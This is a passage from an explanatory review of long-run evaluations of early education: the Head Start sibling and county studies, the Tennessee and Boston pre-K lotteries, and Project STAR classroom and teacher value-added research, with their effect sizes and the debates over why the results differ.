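| Test scores, ages 5 to 6 | 0.15 (0.09) | 0.06 (0.07) |
| Test scores, ages 11 to 14 | 0.06 (0.06) | −0.05 (0.07) |
| Adult index, measured to 2014 | 0.17 (0.07) | −0.15 (0.07) |

In Deming's cohort, the adult benefit shrank from 0.23 to 0.17 SD but did not disappear. Part of the drop came from a smaller difference in the share who were neither working nor studying. Head Start children were 7 percentage points less likely than their siblings to be in that group in 2004. By 2014 the difference was 3 points and no longer statistically significant. The Head Start children had stayed in school 0.3 years longer but were not clearly more likely to have finished college.

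The estimated effect on their earnings was 7 percent, with a standard error of about 12 points, so it is consistent with Deming's projected gain, no gain, or a loss. In dollars the estimate was slightly negative. Pages and colleagues calculate that 0.3 years of extra schooling should raise earnings by only 1 to 3.5 percent, which is too small an effect for these data to detect reliably. Children whose mothers had scored low on a cognitive test showed the clearest gains. Their adult index was 0.38 SD higher, and their earnings were also much higher.

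In the younger cohort, the adult effect was negative. Head Start children were 8 percentage points more likely than their siblings to be neither working nor studying, and 4 percentage points more likely to have a diagnosed learning disability. When Pages and colleagues pooled all 3,768 children who qualified, the average effect on adult outcomes was close to zero.

### Counties and school budgets

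Another group of studies uses the gradual spread of Head Start. Counties received their first grants in different years, so a four-year-old might have had a center nearby while a seven-year-old in the same county was already too old for it. Researchers compare the outcomes of such children, then check the difference against that between children of the same ages in counties that started earlier or later. Parents' choices about which child to send do not affect the comparison. Other War on Poverty programs reached poor counties in the same years and could distort the result, but this is less of a concern for programs that helped both children, as a community health center would have.

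Bailey, Sun and Timpe (2020), in *Prep School for Poor Kids*, used census data for 2000 to 2018, linked to records of each person's date and county of birth. (Martha Bailey, the lead author, is not the Drew Bailey who studies fade-out.) They report that Head Start children got 0.65 more years of schooling than the comparison group, and that their rates of college enrollment and completion were 8.5 percent and 39 percent higher. If 10 in 100 would otherwise have finished college, a 39 percent increase means about 14 did.

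Other studies of Head Start's early years also found lasting benefits. Gibbs describes work by Thompson that found better health, schooling and work outcomes up to age 48. Gibbs and Andrew Barr found in 2022 that the benefits reached the next generation. The children of women who had lived near an early Head Start center stayed in school longer, had fewer teenage births and were less involved in crime.

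The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. County studies measure the effect of living near a center, and researchers divide that effect by the increase in attendance to get the effect on participants. Thompson put the increase at 24 percentage points, while Barr and Gibbs put it at 53. A graduation gain of 2 points among all eligible children would therefore be about 8 points per participant using Thompson's figure and about 4 using Barr and Gibbs's.

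Rucker Johnson and Kirabo Jackson (2019) asked whether Head Start's effect depended on the schools children attended next. They studied people born before 1976, using differences in Head Start spending and in later public school spending. According to Pages and colleagues' report of the results, Head Start raised poor children's adult earnings by about 10 percent when later school spending was average. The gain was about 18 percent when school spending was 10 percent higher, and about 3 percent, which was not significant, when it was 10 percent lower. Bailey, Watts and Hart call this the strongest example of good schools sustaining early gains, though they doubt that it is a general rule.

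### Why the studies disagree

Most of the positive adult results concern children who attended Head Start before the 1990s, while the null or negative results mainly concern children who attended later. The difference could have several explanations.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two sibling cohorts. Their effects on the adult index, 0.17 and −0.15 SD, differ by 0.32 SD. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.07² + 0.07²), or about 0.10, so the gap is more than three standard errors. The younger cohort's true effect could still be zero, because its estimate is only about two standard errors below zero. When Pages and colleagues divided the children by birth year in another way, the effect was −0.25 SD for those born after 1987, with a standard error of 0.14.

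Home life may have improved more than Head Start did. The younger cohort scored higher on the adult index than Deming's cohort, by 0.50 SD among children without preschool but only 0.22 SD among Head Start children. Part of the gap between cohorts comes from the survey's design, because all the mothers were aged 14 to 22 in 1979 and the later children therefore had older mothers, with a median age at birth of 28 instead of 20. Mothers' age appeared to be the main factor in a statistical breakdown of the gap. But direct tests found no evidence that mothers' age, family resources or other background factors explained the change in Head Start's effect. Better homes should also only shrink the program's benefit, not make it negative, unless they had become better for these children than Head Start.

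The spread of other preschools is a good explanation for the trial's small effects but a poor one for the younger siblings' results, because Pages and colleagues compared Head Start with no preschool, not with other centers. Growing school budgets are also a poor explanation for the siblings' results. School spending per pupil has risen by 49 percent since 1990, which should have made Head Start's later effects larger if Johnson and Jackson are right.

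Sibling studies may overstate Head Start's benefits, because families that send one child and keep another at home tend to be large, and the program seems to help children in large families more. When Miller, Shenhav and Grosz gave more weight to families that resemble the typical Head Start family, the effect on white participants' schooling shrank by 83 percent in one data set. Pages and colleagues made the same correction, which reduced some of the benefits in Deming's cohort but barely changed the adult index. The correction therefore casts some doubt on the older gains but doesn't explain the later losses.

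The losses could be explained by a change in which child parents sent. If more parents in the 1990s sent the child who was already struggling, Head Start would look harmful. The siblings did not differ on an overall index of recorded background characteristics, but the survey did not record why parents chose one child over another. Benefits that spread from one sibling to another would hide part of the program's effect, but this spillover would have to have grown much stronger over time to produce the pattern.

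The program itself also changed. Enrollment rose from about 500,000 in 1990 to 900,000 in 2000, and quality may have suffered, although funding grew even faster. But Gibbs reports a 2023 study by Kose that goes against this explanation. It found that the 1990s funding increases raised children's later test scores in Texas, especially among Hispanic children from poor families.

In her 2026 review, Gibbs concludes that Head Start improved adult outcomes for children who attended from the late 1960s through the 1990s, with no clear decline over time in its effect on high school graduation. Gibbs co-authored one of the studies she reviews, and the estimates she compares are too imprecise to rule out a decline. The case for adult benefits is strong for the program's first two decades, when the alternatives were poor, and studies of that period using different methods reach similar results. It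 is unsettled for children who attended after 1990. Gibbs also points out that the children in the national trial are now in their twenties and that researchers could link them to college and tax records at a reasonable cost, though nobody had done so as of her review.

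## Public pre-kindergarten in Tennessee and Boston: two lotteries with different long-run results

Researchers followed the children in Head Start's national trial only to third grade. They have followed children for longer in Tennessee and Boston, which offer public pre-kindergarten (pre-K), a year of school for four-year-olds. Both had more applicants than places, so they admitted children by lottery, and researchers later looked the applicants up in official records. In Tennessee, children admitted to pre-K started school ahead of those who weren't, but had fallen behind them by third grade. In Boston, the admitted children did no better on state tests in any grade, but more of them finished high school and more went straight on to college.

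### Tennessee's program and its trial

Tennessee Voluntary Pre-K began with pilot classes in 1996 and went statewide in 2005. The state requires at least 5.5 hours of teaching a day, classes of no more than 20, a licensed teacher on a public school salary, a classroom assistant and a curriculum from an approved list. According to Vanderbilt University, whose researchers ran the trial, the program served over 18,000 children from low-income families in 2018–19 and cost $86 million, or about $4,800 per child.

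Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior*, followed applicants from 79 oversubscribed sites through sixth grade. For the school years starting in 2009 and 2010, each site put its applicants in random order and offered places down the list until the classes were full. Of the 2,990 children in the sample, all poor enough to qualify for free or reduced-price school lunches, 1,852 got an offer and 1,138 went on a wait list. State records supplied their test scores from third grade on and data on discipline, attendance and special education.

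Those records contain no scores from before third grade. Earlier scores come from a smaller group of 1,076 children whose parents let the researchers test them at the start and end of pre-K and every year through third grade.

### From a lead to a deficit

At the end of the pre-K year, the children who had attended were clearly ahead, especially in early literacy. The gains were largest for children who had started with low scores and for those whose first language was not English. Most of this lead was gone by the end of kindergarten. The program children were also less likely to repeat kindergarten, but that advantage disappeared by second grade. Education Week reported in 2015 that the program children were already behind by the end of second grade, though most of the gaps in those years were small enough to be due to chance.

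The state tests in third and sixth grade gave clearer results. The table shows the effects of being offered a place and of attending because of the offer. Negative numbers for tests mean the control group did better.

| Outcome | Effect of an offer | Effect of attending | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, third grade | −0.06 SD | −0.12 SD | 0.146 |
| Math, third grade | −0.12 SD | −0.23 SD | 0.006 |
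| Science, third grade | −0.10 SD | −0.19 SD | 0.016 |
| English, sixth grade | −0.13 SD | −0.24 SD | 0.002 |
| Math, sixth grade | −0.18 SD | −0.33 SD | under 0.001 |
| Science, sixth grade | −0.13 SD | −0.25 SD | 0.002 |
| Ever broke a school rule, through sixth grade | +4.7 points | +8.8 points | 0.004 |
| Ever committed a major offense, through sixth grade | +2.8 points | +5.2 points | 0.043 |
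| In special education, sixth grade | +3.3 points | +6.2 points | 0.010 |
| In the expected grade or above, sixth grade | −0.8 points | −1.6 points | 0.531 |

As in the Head Start trial, some children in both groups attended the program, 87 percent of those with an offer and 34 percent of the wait-list group. The offer therefore raised attendance by about 53 percentage points, so each effect of attending is about 1.9 times (1 ÷ 0.53) the effect of an offer. The p-value is the same for both columns because the multiplication scales the estimate and its standard error equally.

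A deficit of 0.33 SD in sixth-grade math is large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average child who attended scored higher than only about 37 percent of comparable children who did not. The behavior gaps are harder to judge. By sixth grade, 23.1 percent of the children with an offer had broken a school rule at least once, compared with 18.5 percent of the control group, and the gap had grown every year. The attendance rates were 97.1 and 97.5 percent, respectively, a statistically significant difference but less than one school day a year.

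The deficit clearly lasted through sixth grade, but it's uncertain whether it was still growing after fourth grade. Durkin and colleagues weighted their sample to resemble the program's children statewide and estimated that the effect of attending on reading was −0.18 SD in third grade and −0.29, −0.29 and −0.28 SD in fourth, fifth and sixth. In math, the effects for the same grades were −0.29, −0.37, −0.25 and −0.40 SD. They describe the negative effects as strongest in sixth grade, which is true of math but not of reading. The state also changed its tests in 2015–16, and a breakdown during the switch wiped out one cohort's fourth-grade scores and the other's fifth-grade scores.

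### Objections to the Tennessee result

The children the researchers tested directly may not represent all the applicants. State officials, citing confidentiality rules, let the team contact the 2009 parents only through a mailing from a state office, and 24 percent agreed to take part. In 2010 the researchers could ask parents during the application, and 68 percent agreed. If more ambitious parents signed up at a higher rate in the program group than in the control group, that difference could explain some of the program group's early lead.

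Durkin and colleagues reply that the two groups had similar scores and family backgrounds before pre-K, and that the effects did not differ significantly between the low-consent and high-consent cohorts. The objection also applies only to the early lead, because the later results come from state records, which required no consent and cover nearly all the children. The directly tested children also fell behind, but by less. In sixth-grade math, the effect of a pre-K offer was −0.11 SD for them and −0.18 SD for the full sample.

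Missing records are a more serious problem for some outcomes than for others. The researchers dropped 141 children who entered the draw but did not appear in Tennessee's public schools by third grade, and 10 to 13 percent of the remaining sample lacked the later results. When the team filled the gaps with statistical estimates, the test score deficits barely changed, but the effects on major offenses and special education shrank and were no longer significant, which makes them the weakest findings in the table. The special education gap may not show harm, since most pre-K classes are in elementary schools, where staff have an extra year to notice a child who needs help, and children identified for special education tend to keep that label. *Special Education Outcomes for Students Attending a State-Funded Pre-K Program* (2026), published in *Educational Evaluation and Policy Analysis*, uses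 the same trial.

Some control children went to other preschools. Among the 306 children in the directly tested group who did not attend the state program, 63 percent stayed home with a parent, relative or other caregiver, and 34 percent went to Head Start, a private center or both. Such alternatives can hide a program's benefits, as they did in the Head Start trial, but they are a poor explanation for harm. To account for the whole gap in sixth-grade math, those centers would have had to raise scores by almost a full SD (0.33 ÷ 0.34) compared with both home care and the state program. No preschool in this literature has an effect that large in sixth grade.

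The researchers respond to the possibility that the program was simply bad by noting that it met 9 of the 10 quality standards then set by the National Institute for Early Education Research (NIEER), a center at Rutgers University. Its classrooms also scored as well as those in other states or better on a common rating scale. In a separate study, its effects at kindergarten entry compared favorably with those of more than a dozen other state programs. So Tennessee was typical or above average on the measures that policymakers use, but this doesn't show that the classrooms were good for children, because researchers do not agree on which features matter.

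Steven Barnett, who helps run NIEER, suggested in Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers* that the cause might be how elementary schools treat children who have been to pre-K. "No one knows what went wrong in Tennessee, and that is a real problem," he said. Durkin and colleagues point out that the two groups went on to schools and teachers of similar quality. This doesn't rule out Barnett's explanation, because the same school could still serve the groups differently, for example by making pre-K children sit through letters they already know. Durkin and colleagues also found that the program had a positive effect on third-grade tests for the 12 percent of children who later had both a high-quality school and high-quality teachers, which fits Barnett's suggestion.

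The published correction matters much less than these issues. Durkin and colleagues had swapped the program and control labels in some models, which affected two tables in the online supplement. Those models were a second check on yes-or-no outcomes and on whether the groups were alike at the start. The estimates in the table above come from different models. Durkin and colleagues also note a 2019 reanalysis by Watts, Duncan and Rivas, which found similar effects through third grade using another method.

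The test score deficit is hard to dismiss because the study used random assignment and had official records for 9 in 10 children, and a reanalysis agrees. Its cause is unknown. Durkin and colleagues suggest that pre-K classes teach skills with a ceiling, such as the 26 letters, which other children soon master in kindergarten. This could explain why the lead vanished but not why it reversed. To explain the reversal, they argue that keeping 20 four-year-olds in order takes a lot of adult control, which might leave children with less practice at controlling themselves. They call their explanations speculative. Their comparison with Abecedarian gives mixed support, since its children were more aggressive in the early grades but still did better as adults.

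Dale Farran, one of the researchers, told The Hechinger Report that for poor children "something is not better than nothing." The trial's results support her claim through sixth grade for children who attended in 2009 and 2010. After the early results came out, Tennessee passed the Pre-K Quality Act of 2016, which made sites compete for grants on quality, according to Vanderbilt University's *Latest pre-K program findings renew questions* (2022). Nobody has run a comparable trial of the changed program. Only a fifth of children have access to it, according to NIEER's *Tennessee has Focused on Quality Improvement* (2026).

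### The missing high school results

The children in the Tennessee trial should have finished high school in 2023 and 2024. Vanderbilt University describes a third phase of the study, funded from 2021 to 2024, that tracks all 2,990 of them through high school, including their college entrance scores and whether they graduated. It focuses on how COVID-19 disrupted their schooling. The findings Vanderbilt lists go only through sixth grade.

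The Institute for Family Studies commentary *Pre-K can be bad for some kids* compares the Tennessee and Boston results and raises the hope, without much confidence, that Tennessee's program will, like Boston's, show benefits later. The Tennessee trial has shown no sign of this yet. Boston's children at least did no worse than their control group in elementary and middle school.

### Boston's school lottery

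Boston's public schools offer classes for four-year-olds that any child living in the city can apply to, whatever the family's income. There have never been enough places. Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters (2023), in *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston*, studied children who applied between 1997 and 2003, using the way the district handed out places:

1. Each family ranked the programs it wanted, usually about three.
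2. The district gave priority to children who had a sibling at a school or lived within walking distance.
3. Where children with equal priority outnumbered the places left, a random number decided.
4. The researchers calculated each child's chance of getting any offer, given the family's choices and priorities.
5. They kept the 4,215 children, out of 8,786, whose chance was neither zero nor certain, and compared children who had the same chance but different luck.

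The last two steps are necessary because families choose schools differently. One family might list a single popular school and have a 20 percent chance of an offer, while another lists four less popular ones and has a 90 percent chance. Comparing all winners with all losers would partly compare cautious parents with choosy ones. Among children who all have a 20 percent chance, only the random number determines who gets an offer.

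A lottery offer raised attendance by 65 percentage points and on-time college enrollment by 5.4 points, so the effect of attending is 5.4 ÷ 0.65, or about 8.3 points. The researchers searched a national college enrollment database for the names of about 99 percent of the applicants, which avoids most of the missing data common in long studies.

### What changed in Boston, and what did not

The table gives the effects of attending. An estimate has to be about twice its standard error to be significant at the 5 percent level.

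| Outcome | Control group | Effect of attending | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled in college on time | 45.9% | +8.3 points | 3.0 |
| Enrolled in a four-year college on time | 36.7% | +8.6 points | 3.0 |
| Ever enrolled in college | 65.0% | +5.4 points | 2.9 |
| Ever graduated from college | 32.5% | +5.2 points | 3.4 |
| Graduated from high school | 63.6% | +6.0 points | 3.0 |
| Took the SAT, a college entrance test | 68.5% | +8.5 points | 3.4 |
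| Repeated a grade | 32.5% | −3.6 points | 2.9 |
| In special education, third grade | 14.4% | +0.3 points | 2.2 |
| State math tests, grades 3 to 10 | 0.22 SD below state average | +0.01 SD | 0.06 |
| State English tests, grades 3 to 10 | 0.28 SD below state average | +0.03 SD | 0.06 |
| Good behavior index, middle school | n/a | −0.01 SD | 0.06 |
| Good behavior index, high school | n/a | +0.17 SD | 0.06 |

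The estimated effects on test scores are statistically insignificant, and they are precise enough to rule out average gains above 0.12 SD in math and 0.14 SD in English. Preschool also had no detectable effect on truancy, enrollment in two-year colleges, or the quality of the schools children later attended.

The estimated effect of preschool on on-time college enrollment is 8.3 percentage points. The effect on ever enrolling is smaller, at 5.4 points, because many control children went to college later. The estimated effect on college graduation is positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, partly because the two youngest cohorts were too young to be included. The lottery therefore gives good evidence that preschool increased on-time enrollment, but weaker evidence that it increased graduation.

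The behavior index combines suspensions, truancy, absences and time in juvenile custody. High school suspensions fell by 0.24 per student from an average of 0.66, a drop that was significant only at the 10 percent level. Gray-Lobe and colleagues also report that preschool cut juvenile incarceration by 1 percentage point. This result deserves less weight because the control group's rate was only 0.7 percent, or about 15 students, so the estimated fall is larger than that rate.

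Boys account for most of the gains. Attending pre-kindergarten raised boys' high school graduation rate by 16 points and their behavior index by 0.34 SD, while the effects for girls were a statistically insignificant −4 points and 0.04 SD. A joint test across all outcomes rejects equal effects for boys and girls (p = 0.02).

Data on high school graduation, test scores and discipline come from state records, which include only children who attended public school in Massachusetts. Children offered a place were 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear in these records, so those results are a little less secure than the college ones. The share of girls was also 6 percentage points higher among lottery winners. Girls go to college more often, so this could have inflated the results. The researchers adjusted for sex, and the estimates are only slightly larger without the adjustment.

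The Fordham Institute, an education think tank, is among those who want more evidence. When the first version of the Boston study appeared in 2021, the institute argued that if later schooling wipes out preschool's early gains, it should also determine where children end up. This assumes that preschool affects later outcomes only through test scores. Boston's results suggest otherwise, because behavior improved in high school although scores did not. But no one measured the lottery children's behavior or self-control in preschool, so any explanation of the link between preschool and college is a guess.

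### Why the two results differ

| | Tennessee | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the draw | 2,990, all from low-income families | 4,215, any income; over two-thirds eligible for subsidized lunches |
| Year of pre-K | 2009–10 or 2010–11 | 1997–98 to 2003–04 |
| School day | At least 5.5 hours | 2.5 hours or a full day, depending on the program |
| Curriculum | From a state-approved list | Each principal's choice |
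| Cost per child | About $4,800 | About $13,000 for a full day, half that for a half day |
| Children not in the program | 63% at home | 38% in no preschool, by a rough estimate |
| Latest published results | Sixth grade | College |

The effects of attending pre-K on sixth-grade math were −0.33 SD in Tennessee and −0.02 SD in Boston. The gap of 0.31 SD is about three times its standard error of roughly 0.10, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

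Tennessee's program should have looked better than Boston's, not worse, because it mostly replaced home care, which is easier to improve on than another preschool. Gray-Lobe and colleagues could not see where Boston's losing applicants went, but they used changes in citywide enrollment to estimate that 33 percent of new preschool children would otherwise have been in Head Start and 29 percent in private preschools.

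Written standards do not explain the difference either, because Tennessee's rules were stricter than Boston's were at the time of Boston's lottery, when principals there hired teachers and picked curricula as they liked. A survey of Boston's preschools in 2005–06, just after the city began a rapid expansion, found problems with instruction, sanitation and safety. The curriculum and coaching that made the preschools well known came later. Boston did spend more than Tennessee, and its teachers were highly qualified. In the same survey, all had bachelor's degrees and 56 percent had master's degrees. Mikdash reports suggestive evidence from Texas that the benefits of state pre-K depend on how well a program is funded rather than on access alone. That fits the results in Tennessee and Boston, but the two programs differ in too many ways to test it.

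Family income might explain part of the difference in results, because Tennessee's trial included only poor children. In Boston, the effect on state math scores was −0.08 SD for children eligible for subsidized lunches and +0.18 SD for the others. But the poorer children's on-time college enrollment still rose by 7 percentage points, against 13 for the others, and their high school behavior index rose by 0.24 SD. Most of the differences by income are too imprecise to tell from chance. Even so, among Boston's poor children, flat or slightly negative effects on test scores went together with better results at 18.

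The studies also measured different outcomes. Tennessee has no published data on high school graduation or college, where most of Boston's benefits appeared. On the outcomes both studies measured, the two programs differ less than their reputations suggest. Neither program reduced special education or changed how many children repeated a grade. The results differ mainly on test scores and discipline before high school, where Tennessee's children did worse than their control group and Boston's did about the same as theirs.

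### How an early judge would have scored each program

A judge who saw only scores from the end of pre-K would have approved Tennessee's program and probably expanded it. Boston's lottery children took no tests at that point, but children who attended the reformed program a few years later had early gains in academic skills and self-control. A judge relying on those gains would have approved Boston's program too. Approval would have been right for Boston but, on the evidence through sixth grade, wrong for Tennessee. The later Boston children's gains were undetectable by third grade, so Boston may be a case of fade-out followed by later benefits, like Perry, rather than a program that never raised scores.

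Someone judging only by third-grade scores would have rejected both programs. Tennessee's pre-K children scored below the control group in math and science. Boston's program cost up to $13,000 per child, which would have seemed a poor return for effects of 0.02 SD in math and −0.05 SD in English, neither statistically significant. Reading scores alone would not have distinguished the two programs, because Tennessee's reading effect of −0.12 SD was not statistically significant either.

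Durkin and colleagues describe a lottery study by Weiland and others of later applicants to Boston's public preschools, which found no effect on third-grade tests, grade repetition or special education. The study compared children who won a place at their first-choice school with those who did not. Of those who did not, 72 percent went to another of Boston's public preschools and only 3 percent went to no preschool, so the result does not show that public preschool in Boston had no effect.

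The effects of Boston's program on tests and behavior were still near zero in eighth grade. The first clear benefits appeared in high school, about ten years after the children left preschool, so evaluators who waited a few more years would still have wrongly judged the program ineffective.

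## Project STAR: kindergarten classrooms, faded scores and adult earnings

Boston's state test scores did not predict the benefits that came later. In Project STAR, a class-size experiment in Tennessee, scores at the end of kindergarten predicted fairly well how much a better classroom would raise pupils' earnings in their twenties, but scores a few years later predicted almost no gain. Waiting for the fourth-grade results would therefore have led to a less accurate judgment of the classrooms than using the kindergarten scores alone.

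### The experiment and the tax records

Project STAR (Student/Teacher Achievement Ratio) ran from 1985 to 1989 in 79 schools, which randomly assigned one cohort of children to small classes of 13 to 17 pupils or regular classes of 20 to 25. The children were supposed to stay in the same type of class from kindergarten through third grade and then return to regular classes. About 6,300 children joined in kindergarten and another 5,200 in the next three grades. The schools randomly assigned these later entrants and the teachers as well. The project drew disproportionately from poor areas, and 60 percent of the pupils qualified for subsidized lunches.

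Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2010), in *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?*, linked 95 percent of the 11,571 pupils to federal tax records. Employers report wages and colleges report tuition payments to the tax authority, so the researchers could track the pupils' earnings and college attendance to age 27. They matched pupils from small and regular classes at the same rate.

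The main analysis depends on children having been assigned to particular classrooms at random, but the project's reports do not clearly document how schools placed them. The parents' tax records are consistent with random assignment, since family income, home ownership and the mother's age differed between kindergarten classrooms by no more than chance would produce.

### What small classes did

By the end of their first year, pupils in small classes scored 4.8 percentile points higher within the STAR sample than pupils in regular classes. The gain shrank after third grade, when everyone returned to regular classes, and was no longer statistically significant by eighth grade. Cascio and Staiger showed in 2012 that the way researchers standardize scores can produce some apparent fade-out, but noted that this cannot explain the sharp drop in STAR.

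The earnings results were inconclusive. Between ages 25 and 27, pupils from small classes earned $124 a year less than the others, on an average of $15,912, with a standard error of $336. Across all pupils, each extra percentile on the first test was associated with about $90 more in yearly earnings, so a gain of 4.8 percentiles would predict an extra $432 a year. The estimate for small classes is too imprecise to distinguish a gain of that size from no gain. Men from small classes earned $798 more (standard error $498) and women $1,130 less (standard error $435). The loss for women is statistically significant, but the researchers compared several groups on several outcomes, so it could be due to chance.

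College results were clearer. Dynarski, Hyman and Schanzenbach (2011), in *Experimental Evidence on the Effect of Childhood Investments on Postsecondary Attainment*, used a national database to track the pupils' college records to about age 30. Small classes raised the share who ever enrolled in college by 2.7 percentage points, from 38.5 percent. The gain was 7.3 points in the poorest third of schools. Small classes raised the share with a degree by 1.6 points, though significant only at the 10 percent level. Pupils from small classes were still finishing degrees at a higher rate in their late twenties, which may be why no earnings gain had appeared by 27.

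Dynarski and colleagues then asked whether the early scores could have predicted the college result. In a national survey of children born around the same time, a score 1 SD higher between ages six and nine went with a 16-point higher chance of attending college. Small classes raised average scores from kindergarten through third grade by 0.17 SD, so the prediction is

0.17 × 16 = 2.72 percentage points

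This is almost exactly the measured effect. The match is partly luck, because the measured effect has a standard error of about one point. But the researchers also found that small classes had no remaining effect on college entry once they adjusted for the early scores. In this trial, small classes don't seem to have affected college enrollment through anything the early tests missed.

### Measuring a classroom by the classmates' scores

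Class size is only one way in which classrooms differ. A class may also have a better teacher, calmer pupils or less noise outside the window, and nobody recorded most of these differences. Chetty and colleagues combined them in one measure:

class quality = average end-of-year score of the pupil's classmates − average end-of-year score of all the pupil's schoolmates in that grade

A pupil's class quality is the average score of her classmates minus the average score of all the other kindergartners at her school, so her own score is in neither average. If those averages are 55 and 50, her class quality is 5. Because the school placed her in that class at random, her classmates' scores should be unrelated to her later earnings unless something in the classroom affected both.

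The measure of a child's class quality must exclude her own score, because a child who scores well raises the class average and also tends to earn more as an adult. If her score were included, "good" classes would appear to raise earnings even if classrooms made no difference.

Leaving out her score does not remove the problem completely. A bright child may help classmates learn, which raises their scores, and then earn more simply because she is bright. The researchers used fade-out to work out how large this bias could be. If it were large, class quality would also go with high eighth-grade scores, because bright children do well on those tests too. In fact, one extra percentile of class quality went with only 0.057 percentiles in eighth grade. A pupil's own first score predicted the eighth-grade score about ten times as strongly, at 0.597 per percentile. Even if the whole 0.057 came from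 bright children helping their classmates, the bias in earnings would be at most

(0.057 ÷ 0.597) × $90 ≈ $8.60 a year

The measured effect of class quality on earnings was $50.61 per percentile, so this bias could account for at most 17 percent of it. But twenty or so classmates give only a rough measure of class quality, and the researchers calculate that this error shrinks the estimated effect by about 23 percent.

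The measure cannot show what made a classroom good. Kindergartners whose teacher had more than 10 years of experience later earned $1,093 more a year than the others, but this doesn't prove that experience itself helped, because less able teachers may have left the profession earlier. The researchers found no such difference for children who joined the project in later grades.

### The kindergarten score and the later scores

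For children who started in kindergarten, the table shows how much a class of 1 SD higher quality raised test scores in each grade, and how much extra yearly income each gain would predict, given how scores in that grade relate to adult earnings. Chetty and colleagues report the predictions for kindergarten and fourth grade, and the other two use the same calculation.

| Test | Gain from a better kindergarten class | Predicted gain in yearly earnings |
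|---|---|---|
| End of kindergarten | 6.27 percentiles | $588 |
| End of first grade | 1.50 percentiles | $148 |
| Fourth grade | 0.42 percentiles | $40 |
| Eighth grade | 0.57 percentiles | $85 |

The actual earnings gain between ages 25 and 27 was $483 a year. One year after kindergarten, 24 percent of the test-score gain remained (1.50 ÷ 6.27), and the gains in fourth and eighth grade were too small to distinguish from zero. Yet the earnings gain was close to the amount predicted from kindergarten scores and about 12 times the amount predicted from fourth-grade scores. In the full sample, which includes children who joined after kindergarten, a class 1 SD higher in quality also raised college attendance by about 1 percentage point. The difference in earnings was small until the pupils were about 24 and then widened.

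The $483 estimate has a standard error of about $225, so its 95 percent range runs from roughly $40 to $920. That range includes both the kindergarten and eighth-grade predictions, and the fourth-grade prediction is right at its edge. The full sample gives a more precise estimate of $455, with a range of about $150 to $760. Classrooms very probably affected earnings, but it is less certain that the kindergarten score predicted the size of the effect as well as it seemed to.

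An evaluator would have had good reason to trust eighth-grade scores over kindergarten scores, even though kindergarten scores are better for judging whether a kindergarten classroom helped its pupils. Eighth-grade scores predict earnings better, at $149 per percentile against $94, and kindergarten scores added nothing to a prediction that used both. But eighth-grade scores reflect family, ability and nine years of schooling, all of which matter for earnings, while the effect of one kindergarten year has almost vanished from them.

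Early test scores also didn't capture much of what classrooms did for later earnings. Chetty and colleagues tested whether earnings clustered by kindergarten classroom, regardless of classmates' scores. They did (p = 0.026), and a 1 SD increase in classroom quality, measured this way, raised earnings by about $1,520 a year, or 9.6 percent. Only about a fifth of the variation in these classroom effects was related to class quality as measured by test scores. Some of the rest arises because the measure is imprecise, but some classrooms probably raised earnings without raising scores. Someone comparing two kindergarten classrooms by their end-of-year scores would have picked the better one more often than not, but would have missed most of the difference in their effects on earnings.

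The link between scores and earnings also depends on how a classroom raises the scores. A teacher who helps pupils cheat, for example, could raise scores without raising earnings. The researchers assume the link holds for class size when they estimate whether small classes pay for themselves. The average pupil in a small class stayed in one for about two years, at an extra cost of $9,355. If a percentile gained in a smaller class raises earnings as much as one gained in a better class, the gain in lifetime earnings has a present value of $9,460. That barely covers the cost, and the direct estimate of how small classes affect earnings is too imprecise to confirm it.

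Early scores were a good guide to adult effects in STAR, but that doesn't mean they are in other programs. Across 29 childhood programs, Hart and colleagues found only a loose relationship between early skill gains and adult effects, and Tennessee's pre-K children had an early lead that turned into a deficit.

### Teachers whose effects on scores fade

STAR recorded each teacher with only one class, so its data cannot separate the teacher's effect from that of the particular children she taught. Economists measure teachers' effects with records that follow teachers over many years. They calculate a teacher's value-added, which is the average gain in her pupils' test scores after adjustment for differences between the pupils, such as their earlier scores.

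Teachers' effects on test scores fade about as fast as the effects in STAR. A 2010 study by Jacob, Lefgren and Sims, cited by Bailey and colleagues, found that at least three-quarters of a teacher's effect is gone within a year. The corresponding loss for a better kindergarten class in STAR was 76 percent.

The adult effects did not disappear. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2011) found in *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers* that having a teacher 1 SD better in a single grade raised earnings at age 28 by about 1 percent. The STAR researchers, including Chetty and Friedman, had predicted 1.3 to 2.6 percent from the classroom results. The published version, *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2014), used school district and tax records for more than one million children. Those who had better teachers in primary school were also more likely to go to college and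 less likely to have children as teenagers. Replacing a teacher in the bottom 5 percent with an average one would raise a class's combined lifetime income by about $250,000 in present value, or $10,000 per child in a class of 25.

Unlike the STAR pupils, these children were not randomly assigned to teachers. If principals give the best-prepared pupils to certain teachers, those teachers may look better than they are, and their pupils would earn more anyway. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff tested for this by examining scores when teachers moved. If a strong teacher arrives and the pupils are otherwise similar, scores in her new grade should rise by about as much as her value-added predicts. They concluded that the bias from sorting was negligible.

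In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, Rothstein (2017) reproduced their results with North Carolina data but rejected the test. He found that when teachers moved, the preparation of incoming pupils tended to change too, so the new teacher might not have caused a rise in scores. After adjusting for this, he estimated that the variance of the bias was perhaps 10 to 35 percent of the variance of teachers' true effects. The bias would then have a standard deviation about 32 to 59 percent as large as that of the true effects, which is enough to misrank many teachers. In an earlier version, *Revisiting the Impacts of Teachers* (2016), he also reported that the long-run results depend on which background factors the researchers adjust for.

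Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) reply in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, rejecting all of Rothstein's objections, which concern missing data, the test based on teacher moves and the adjustments in the long-run analysis. Their main argument is that his findings also appear in simulated data for which the original method is sound. If so, his findings do not prove bias. But a simulation cannot show how principals in real schools assigned their pupils, so some doubt about the size of the adult effects remains.

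The dispute is mostly about how large the adult effects are and how much of them teachers cause. It does not affect the STAR results, because random assignment removes the problem of sorting. The value-added research covers far more children than STAR's single cohort, but its design is weaker because it depends on statistical adjustment. In both, effects on scores mostly disappeared within a year, and pupils did better as adults.

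### Effort and conduct

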